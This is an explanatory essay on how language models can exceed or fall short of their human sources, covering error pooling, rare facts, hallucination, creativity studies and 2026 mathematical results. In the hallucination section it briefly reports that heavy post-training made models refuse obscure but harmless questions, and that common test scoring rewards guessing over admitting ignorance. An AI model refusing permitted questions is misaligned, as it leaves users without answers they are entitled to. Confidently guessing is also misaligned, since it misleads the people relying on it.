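*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Natalie Abreu and three colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. One of them, skill denoising, is the effect in the chess experiment. The researchers reproduced it with about 54,500 facts about an invented world, which the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. They gave each of 100 simulated experts the correct version of 20 per cent of the facts and a plausible error for the rest, such as the wrong country. They then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. At a temperature of zero it got over 80 per cent of the facts right, while at a temperature of 1 it stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent.

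The threshold of one half in Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with two answers, so the theorem doesn't rule this out, even though each expert is wrong four times in five. Here about 20 experts agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 are scattered over many different errors. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general rule for votes among a model's own replies: as the number of votes grows, the right answer is sure to beat any less probable wrong answer and lose to any more probable one. If 25 of the 80 mistaken experts had copied the same wrong fact from the same book, the model would have repeated it.

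People who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know, an effect researchers call skill selection. Suppose a cardiologist and a dermatologist are each right 95 per cent of the time in their own field and 25 per cent in the other's. Over an equal mix of questions, both score 60 per cent. A model at a temperature of 1 would also score 60 per cent if each wrote equally about both fields. Even at this temperature, it would score 81 per cent if each field's specialist wrote 80 per cent of the texts about it. If the non-specialist wrote 80 per cent instead, the model would score 39 per cent.

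For two experts *a* and *b*, the researchers proved that the model can outperform both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on question *x* and g is again the expert's share of the texts on that question. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. Each expert in their simulation knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, but with enough experts the model's accuracy was almost perfect. The simulated experts were unusually restrained, though. Even at the loosest setting, an expert who knew nothing about a topic would have written down only a fifth of the facts it came across there. Real people often write about topics they know little about.

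The hardest route is skill generalization, in which the model answers a question that none of its sources could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another might know which award that writer won. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that some expert knew in full. They then tested it on two-step questions that no single expert could answer. The model knew nearly all of the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for always guessing the most common answer of the right type.

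They argue that a model should combine facts because doing so saves memory. Once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough, storing the single facts and a rule for joining them is simpler than storing every combination. The model did poorly even though it had seen 80,000 two-step examples and only about 54,500 single facts, which suggests that the argument describes real training loosely at best. Letting the model first write down the intermediate answer, such as the name of the screenwriter, split a question that no expert could answer into two that some expert could, and accuracy rose to over 60 per cent.

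### Judging better than one can write

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) discusses many of the same ideas in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* and adds the case of tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but can't put into words. Someone may recognise a clear patient leaflet at once but be unable to write one or explain what makes it clear.

In Cunningham's model, each leaflet is a list of yes-or-no features, and its quality is a weighted sum of them. A reader's snap judgement uses the correct weights, but the reader's conscious theory of good writing uses different ones. A reader who writes a leaflet follows the faulty theory. A computer given enough of the reader's snap judgements can work out the correct weights. With 20 features there are about a million possible leaflets, too many for a person to read, but the computer can score them all and pick the best.

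Training on human ratings works somewhat like this. Cunningham cites a 2022 study in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He says the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted. The method also depends on people being good judges, and they may be able to judge whether prose is clear but not whether a drug dose is correct.

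Cunningham also distinguishes beating the best person overall from beating the best person on each question. A model that answers heart questions like a cardiologist and skin questions like a dermatologist beats both of them over the whole set, but a heart patient would do just as well with the cardiologist. On his account, a model can beat any one person overall just by cancelling out errors and drawing on specialists. To beat the best person on every question, it would have to combine knowledge that no one person holds, use tacit knowledge, or find patterns that people have missed. For example, he suggests that a model trained on astronomical records might learn a cycle unknown to astronomers. The cycle might appear only when the model continued a table of observations, because it would answer a direct question as an astronomer would. In 2023 he knew of no clear case of this.

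All of these mechanisms start from human answers or judgements. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* that models trained against real-world results can go beyond human knowledge, because people no longer decide which answers count as right.

### When the crowd is wrong

Pooling fails most simply when people share a misconception. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people believe it is Philadelphia because that is the state's largest city. Risk Frontiers describes a survey that used questions like this to show how a majority can be wrong. Adding respondents wouldn't help, since most of them would hold the same belief.

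The survey comes from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), which also proposes a remedy. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give the same answer, and the method picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. If 60 per cent say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania but people predicted that 75 per cent would, the method picks "no". The prediction is higher than the actual share because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others don't. MIT reports that this method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting across questions that included state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. A language model's training text contains many answers but few such predictions, apart from remarks like a doctor's warning that a common belief is wrong.

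Experts can be outvoted on their own subject if enough other people write about it. Suppose specialists write 20 per cent of the texts about a treatment and are right in 90 per cent of them, while a quarter of the other texts are right and half repeat the same outdated advice. The right answer then appears in 38 per cent of all the texts and the outdated one in 40 per cent, so a model at a temperature of zero always gives the outdated advice. If specialists wrote 30 per cent of the texts, the right answer would lead by about 45 per cent to 35 per cent, and the model would always give it. The same problem can arise with facts that hardly any source states correctly.

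Cunningham concludes that language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know. He expects them to do badly on subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if astrology were true. He also suspects that post-training on answers by paid non-experts could make a model worse at using specialist knowledge, but he gives no measurements.

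Pooling also gains little when the voters are too alike, as when developers ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The model may reason differently each time, but its training is the same. *Model Capability Dominates* reports an attempt to make the errors less alike by giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards. It concludes that the idea is wrong and that the model's ability matters far more. Different models can share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best one alone.

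No voting method can pick the right answer if none of the replies contains it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three reasoning models 150 competition mathematics questions and took a majority vote over 16 replies to each. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16 replies. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Running computer programs to work out the answer helped more, and corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement tested.

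## Why do models do worse on rare cases?

Language models make more mistakes on rare cases for two reasons. Sometimes the prompt contains everything needed to work out the answer, but the right answer is an unlikely piece of text and the model writes a more likely one. At other times the answer depends on a fact that appeared once or never in the training text, and the model can't work it out by reasoning. Models that reason before they answer have become much better at problems they can work out, but they have improved far less on missing facts, which they usually have to look up.

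### The pull towards probable text

The best-known demonstration uses rot-13, a cipher that puzzle forums use to hide hints. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" A reader decodes the message by shifting each letter back 13 places, and this works the same way whether the hidden sentence is common or rare.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that it would make a difference to a language model. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for next-token prediction.) Their argument rests on Bayes' rule:

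P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. In a cipher, only one candidate fits, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are never that exact, so wrong candidates keep a little probability, and a very common one can end up more probable than the right answer.

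When GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 version of the test sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13 ("punatrq" and "punagrq"). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's evidence from the code favours "chanted" by 20 to 1, but that "changed" is 1,000 times as common in such a sentence. Combining the two gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "changed". The evidence from the code would have to favour "chanted" by more than 1,000 to 1 to make it the more likely word.

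The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the most probable sentences and 13 per cent of the least probable. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. The rarity of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common on the internet, but under 3 per cent at each of the other 22 shifts. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it returned "To be or not to be". This fits the formula, because when a network can extract almost nothing from the input, its output depends on how common the text is.

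The 13 per cent figure is for the least probable sentences, which were close to nonsense ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?") and which nobody would write. But when sensible sentences had one surprising word, GPT-4 still gave the expected word more often than the right one. McCoy and colleagues also asked for answers without intermediate steps, and they claimed only that improbable answers are harder for models, not impossible.

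In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but it still did worse when the answer was less probable.

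In o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, although it used far more reasoning on the unusual version. The gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", for instance, o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

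### How much of the pull remains in newer models

The pull has shrunk a great deal on mechanical tasks and is hard to detect in at least one 2026 system. It is still easy to find in small models and in larger ones that answer without reasoning first. Later researchers used different tasks from McCoy's, so their results don't form a single trend.

Models from early 2025 still had trouble with ciphers. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, every model tested on two of the harder ciphers got many names wrong, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These errors are revealing because a name can rarely be inferred from the rest of the sentence.

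The clearest later test, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026), asked 15 systems to transcribe images of 1,455 one-page documents in which about 5 per cent of the characters had been altered. A faithful system copies the misspelling "prbolem", whereas one that follows probability writes "problem". When olmOCR-2-7B, a small model built for reading documents, made a mistake on an English word with scrambled letters, it restored the original word 59 per cent of the time. The share was 27 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, under 2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and zero for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash.

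Altering the English pages raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall error rate by at most 0.23 percentage points, about as little as for conventional character-recognition software, which has no language model to bias it. The rise was 1.3 to 2.1 points on Korean pages. GPT-5.4 mini, another commercial model of 2026, had larger increases of about 2 points in English and 4 to 5 in Korean for scrambled and look-alike letters. Lee and colleagues didn't tell the systems to keep misspellings, and many users would be glad of the corrections, though someone copying an old medical record or a contract might not be.

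A familiar problem can mislead a model, just as a familiar sentence can. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent of the originals.

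Memorisation seems to explain part of this. Given the first 40 per cent of each riddle, models could complete up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. But all nine models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how they perform with it on. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy. As the researchers acknowledge, it is also reasonable to expect a trick in a question phrased as a riddle. Hardly anybody would seriously ask an altered question such as "What do you call a fly with wings?"

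*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tests the effects of unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar logic separately. It uses puzzles like Muddy Children, in which each child sees every forehead except their own and must work out from the others' answers whether their own is muddy. Most of the models in the main comparison did just as well when the story was about gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final. Accuracy fell sharply when each character could see only a random selection of the others, so the textbook solution no longer applied.

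That version is harder as well as less familiar, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the worse performance. But on that version, GPT-5 did better with the new stories than with the classic ones, probably because the famous wording led it to give the famous solution.

People are also drawn to the usual answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on questions about everyday cause and effect. People were right about 90 per cent of the time when the usual outcome followed. When a small change in wording meant that it didn't, their accuracy fell to 79 per cent on one type of question and 70 per cent on another. The models also made more errors when the right outcome was less expected.

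### Rare combinations of familiar parts

A case can be rare even though every part of it is well known. The right dose of a common drug for someone with two common illnesses may not appear in any text, but a model could in principle work it out from what textbooks explain about the drug and each illness. It can't work out the year a village clinic opened, so it needs a source that states it.

Programming offers a clean test because a computer can check the result. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems in deliberately awkward languages that few people use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a program in Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub listed 684,596 projects under Python and 125 under Whitespace. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, no model solved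 more than about 11 per cent, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts, with error messages between them. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved none in Whitespace.

A study later in the year weakened what had looked like strong evidence that models can't handle unfamiliar tasks. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same problems in four of the languages and let it work as an agent that could save files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers to each problem. It solved 99.7 per cent, including every problem in Whitespace. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent.

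The two agents often avoided writing the strangest languages directly. To produce a Brainfuck program, they wrote a Python program that generated it. This turned a rare task into a common one and let them name the things a Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

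Weaker models gained much less from the same tools. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11 per cent across the four languages and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25 per cent. A written description of the method didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, but a set of ready-made Python helpers raised its score to 64. The agents also had quick feedback that much professional work lacks, because a faulty program fails as soon as someone runs it on the right test.

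### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also proved that a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to make such errors, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in its training text.

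Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and one in five is the only statement of that person's birthday, perhaps because it comes from an obituary. Suppose also that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them.

Suppose we remove one statement at random before training. There is a one-in-five chance that it was the only statement about its person, in which case the model will never see that birthday. Users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, so the removed statement is equivalent to a random user question. About one question in five will therefore concern a person whose birthday was absent from training. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

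Birthdays don't follow a pattern that a model could learn, so if it never saw a person's birthday, any date it names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a fifth of the questions are about such people and the model always names a date, it will get 364/365 of that fifth wrong, which is 19.9 per cent of all the questions. Any mistakes about birthdays it did see would raise this error rate.

The model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. The full theorem allows for that, and gives a lower limit that holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

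error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of statements about people who appear in no other statement, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of statements. With *s* at 20 per cent and δ at zero, the limit is about 19 per cent for a billion statements but 8 per cent for a million, so the simple rule works only with a lot of data.

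The last term, δ, measures how far the total probability that the model gives to its more confident answers is from the probability of those same answers in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. People who write about birthdays mostly state them, and seldom write that they don't know them. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked evidence would therefore differ from the text, which would make δ large and remove the guarantee of errors.

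The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no false statements. False statements in real text would raise the error rate, but many facts are easier to guess from clues than birthdays are, which would lower it. For example, someone who guesses that a country's capital is its largest city will be right far more often than once in 365. The one-fifth figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for birthdays in a real training set.

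Kalai and colleagues state that such errors are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. A program that answered only from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything.

### Why later training hasn't removed the guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under this scoring, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

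They propose that each question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right would lose one point on average, so the model should decline to give it.

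This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much false information would disappear if the tests changed. Post-training can also make models too cautious. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes research in which heavy post-training made models refuse obscure but harmless questions.

### What helps with rare facts

A fact that rarely appears in the training text rarely adjusts the model's weights, and later training on common material can overwrite the change. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that a model's recall improves with its size and with how often a topic appears, and that larger models could recall less-cited scientific papers. However, recalling even rarer material takes a disproportionate increase in capacity.

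*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. The best three failed to recall any verified account in only 2.2 to 2.7 per cent of cases. Recalling every account was much harder. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5 per cent of the time on average, and the best open model with over a trillion parameters did so 52 per cent of the time.

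Models fail to produce some facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The leading models had stored the obscure facts at nearly the same rate as the popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the obscure ones when they answered directly. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B often had not stored the obscure facts.

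Longer reasoning has produced only small measured gains in how well mid-sized models recall what they have stored. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found that reasoning raised the share of facts known to Gemma 4 12B from 10.0 to 11.7 per cent in English and from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent in Arabic. Over three-quarters of the facts remained unknown in both languages. For gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model, about 20 times as much reasoning added 4.6 percentage points in Arabic, across 150,001 facts. These models have probably stored fewer obscure facts than the leading ones, so they have less to recall. Consistent with this, *Blind Men and the Elephant* reports that reasoning substantially improved complete recall in some of the most capable models.

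Developers can also give rare examples more weight in training or have a stronger model write new ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* warns that extra weight can make a model forget common material, and that repeated training on generated text gradually erases the real rare cases. Rare examples are also the ones models most readily repeat word for word, which is a privacy problem if the example is somebody's medical record. Other methods edit a single fact directly in the model's weights. They work for isolated corrections, but many edits in a row damage related facts and eventually the whole model.

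Retrieval lets a model look up facts that were missing from its training, including facts from last week. Software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This is the most direct answer to the singleton problem because it supplies the missing evidence. But it works only as well as the search, and search systems can also favour popular documents. Retrieved text can cause the model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory, and documents may contradict one another. The survey discusses these benefits and limits but gives no overall figure for the gain.

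Models may also handle rare subjects less well even when they are given the facts. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, short lists of facts about famous and obscure subjects and asked for descriptions in English, Italian or Spanish. The descriptions of obscure subjects tended to be less similar in meaning to ones people had written or checked, and the models were less certain of their wording. This is weak evidence that the models got the facts wrong, because an unfamiliar name is an improbable string of letters that raises measured uncertainty even in a perfect sentence, and the different measures of quality didn't consistently agree.

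Retrieval can find only what someone has written down and made searchable. The explanation for an unusual patient's symptoms may not be in any document, and an obscure court ruling may be in a database that the software can't reach. In those cases the model still has to recognise that it lacks the answer, but the usual scoring does little to train it to do so.

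## Can a model match the best people in a field?

Language models have matched or passed the best people in some fields, mainly those where a computer can check the answers. In the second half of 2026, they settled several problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A model limited to the typical level of its sources could not have done this. Creative work is harder to judge. Experiments up to 2025 mostly placed models near or above the average person and below the best. In a larger experiment from 2026, the models' best ideas beat the best human ones. Much of the difference between these results comes from how researchers set the task and scored the answers.

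### Tests of creativity

Psychologists often test creativity by asking people for unusual uses of an ordinary object such as a brick. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test, the Alternate Uses Task, to 256 people and three chatbots, two of them versions of ChatGPT. According to a summary in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots did better on average, but the best people equalled or beat them. The study used a small sample of chatbot answers, and the models are long out of date.

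Domanti and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students. GPT-4o's ideas were more original than the less creative students' ideas but less original than the more creative students'. Its scores clustered around the human average, and none were as low as the students' worst or as high as their best. Of the creativity experiments, this one best fits the description of an averaging machine.

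For *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave the Alternate Uses Task to 14 models early that year. All of them beat the average person, but only 0.28 per cent of their answers reached the level of the human top tenth. A model can score above the human average and still rarely reach the top if its answers vary little. Suppose people's scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so the top tenth starts at about 119. A model that averages 105 with a standard deviation of 5 beats the average person, but only about 0.2 per cent of its answers reach 119.

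At a rate of 0.28 per cent, someone who asks a model for a single idea will almost never get one that ranks in the top tenth of human ideas. A thousand answers would include about three that good, but somebody would have to pick them out.

A different kind of test gave a similar result. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) asked models for chains of 20 associated words and scored each chain by how far apart the words were in meaning, using a program that represents words as lists of numbers. It compared the scores with older data from people given the same starting words. Leading models did about as well as a representative sample of American adults, and professional actors did better than both. Human scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850, and model scores from 0.689 to 0.825.

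This scoring has an obvious weakness in that it rewards distance without measuring whether the words make sense together, so a list of words picked at random from a dictionary would do well. Qiu and Hu also ran nearly all the models at a temperature of zero, which discourages unusual words. The models' scores correlate fairly well (0.74) with a public ranking of models by creative writing, which suggests that the test captures some real differences between models. It is less clear that a gap of 0.025 between the best actor and the best model means much.

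Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, used tasks closer to real work. Teams of people and teams of model agents proposed solutions to six problems, including plastic waste, employees leaving a firm, and an invented epidemic that made people apologize. Five human raters scored the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. Multiplying gives a low score to ideas that are novel but useless. An idea with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness scores 0.09, while one with 0.5 for each scores 0.25.

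The top idea from the model teams scored 0.77 and the top human idea 0.48, a margin that the paper reports as 58 per cent. This comparison favours the models, because they contributed 4,541 ideas and people only 341, and a larger sample is more likely to include a very high score. But the models' advantage doesn't depend on the top scores alone. The top 5 per cent of the models' ideas scored at least 0.47, compared with at least 0.31 for the top 5 per cent of human ideas. The average model idea scored 0.297, close to that human threshold. The models' ideas were much more novel than the human ideas and about equally useful.

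The tasks probably matter more than newer models or teamwork between agents in explaining why Hu and colleagues found no human lead at the top. A model trained on text about enzymes, deposit schemes and supply chains has a lot to combine when the subject is plastic waste, but very little of that helps it suggest a use for a brick. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, within weeks of the tests by Haase and colleagues, so newer models don't explain the result. Teamwork doesn't explain it either, since single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, far above the human teams' average of 0.151.

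The choice of human opponents matters too. The strongest group in Qiu and Hu's study were professional actors. But beating 114 teams on six general problems doesn't show how the models would fare against the best specialists in plastics or logistics. The raters also judged usefulness from the written idea, which is an easier test than putting the idea into practice.

### Unpublished problems in physics

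Theoretical physics allows a comparison between models and specialists on questions with definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations from experts who had not published the results. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some parameters, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and an expert in a neighbouring specialty much longer.

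One problem is to redo a published five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions. The solver has to find the right paper, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them numerically, taking special care where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra and Opus both got 46. The physicists infer that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature, because a person would have had to look up the notation in some of the problems to understand it.

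When the experts rechecked several other problems that Astra had seemed to get wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case. This procedure would have missed any error that Astra and an expert both made. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that Astra was more reliable at this work than some of the people who know it best. Astra also had a far broader range than any of them, since no physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

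Some of the other models' errors are consistent with a pull towards familiar text. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions, although the question was about four. On another problem, Opus used starting data from a published paper instead of the data in the prompt. Astra avoided both mistakes.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent through the set only once. They can't rule out that some answers leaked, because a few contributors had used AI tools. They describe the set as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. It contains no important open problems, because the team advised anyone who had solved one to publish the solution instead.

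### Problems that specialists had not solved

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a previously open problem in mathematics. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, moves almost everything but keeps its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must also keep the points of some smaller region, like that axis, within the region. The model constructed a well-behaved operator that doesn't do this for any such region.

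The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three separate checking programs. It also confirms that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in a wider class of spaces, so a proof about those would have added little.

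A week earlier, OpenAI had released a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best mix of quantities under fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional needs. Known methods were already efficient in one sense, but their guaranteed number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and limits and grows no faster than a fixed power of that number. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the "two big open problems in optimization".

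The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in the same release. The conjecture is about many-sided shapes in high dimensions, and holds that a fairly short route along the edges connects any two corners. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls making it the subject of an open online collaboration between mathematicians in 2010, and doing the same in 2015 for the sunflower conjecture, a question about patterns in overlapping sets. The volunteers, some of them experts, settled neither question. The model settled both in OpenAI's papers of 24 November, disproving the Hirsch conjecture and proving the sunflower conjecture.

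Specialists had started to take such results seriously in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old guess about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the disproof as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had done it alone. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt calls it the first result by an autonomous AI that was exciting in itself and not just as a sign of future progress.

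### What is left of the forecast against breakthroughs

If mathematics counts as a science, these results contradict the prediction in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models in their current architecture will never make scientific breakthroughs. The article appeared in March 2026, two months before the unit distance result. It attributed models' best mathematical results to recombined patterns and voting among answers, and said models were brittle on new problems that require a proof.

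McBride could reply that the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose designs are unpublished, may differ from the architecture he had in mind, but the evidence from known methods weakens this reply. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by writing out its proofs without any tools. Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calling the model "a next-word prediction machine" that had produced creative proofs. Olympiad problems are far easier than frontier research problems, but they are new each year and require proofs.

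A narrower version of the prediction, about true ideas that contradict several accepted beliefs at once, has not been disproved so far. McBride's examples are the iPhone and special relativity. Physicists in 1905 treated time as absolute and light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. Einstein gave up both assumptions together. McBride thinks a model trained on the writings of the time would have kept repeating Newton.

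Mathematical results rarely require this. A proof has to agree with everything already proved, and a disproof overturns only an expectation. Researchers didn't even share an expectation about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts reports that some thought it true, some thought it false, and most would not have bet either way. As of October 2026, Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics, the field McBride's example comes from.

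McBride acknowledges that no benchmark measures this kind of originality, so the narrow claim is hard to test. Researchers could test it directly by training a model only on text from before 1905 and giving it the experimental results that puzzled physicists at the time. But a failure would be hard to interpret, since nearly every physicist of the period failed too.

### How training and search get past imitation

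For mathematics and programming, companies use a kind of post-training called reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for being right rather than for matching its sources. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt that works gets full marks even if no person has written down the method it uses.

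The formula for preference training also shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the model's earlier probabilities. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer before training and *p′* the chance in the ideal result, then

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Setting β to 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A solution the model previously produced once in 10,000 attempts would appear in about 69 per cent of them. Lowering the temperature could never make such a rare answer the usual one.

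Repeated attempts have a similar effect without changing the weights. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At *p* = 1 per cent, it is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. A majority vote would discard a correct answer that appears in only one of 100 attempts. A reliable checker would keep it, so the system's performance would depend almost entirely on its best attempt rather than its average one.

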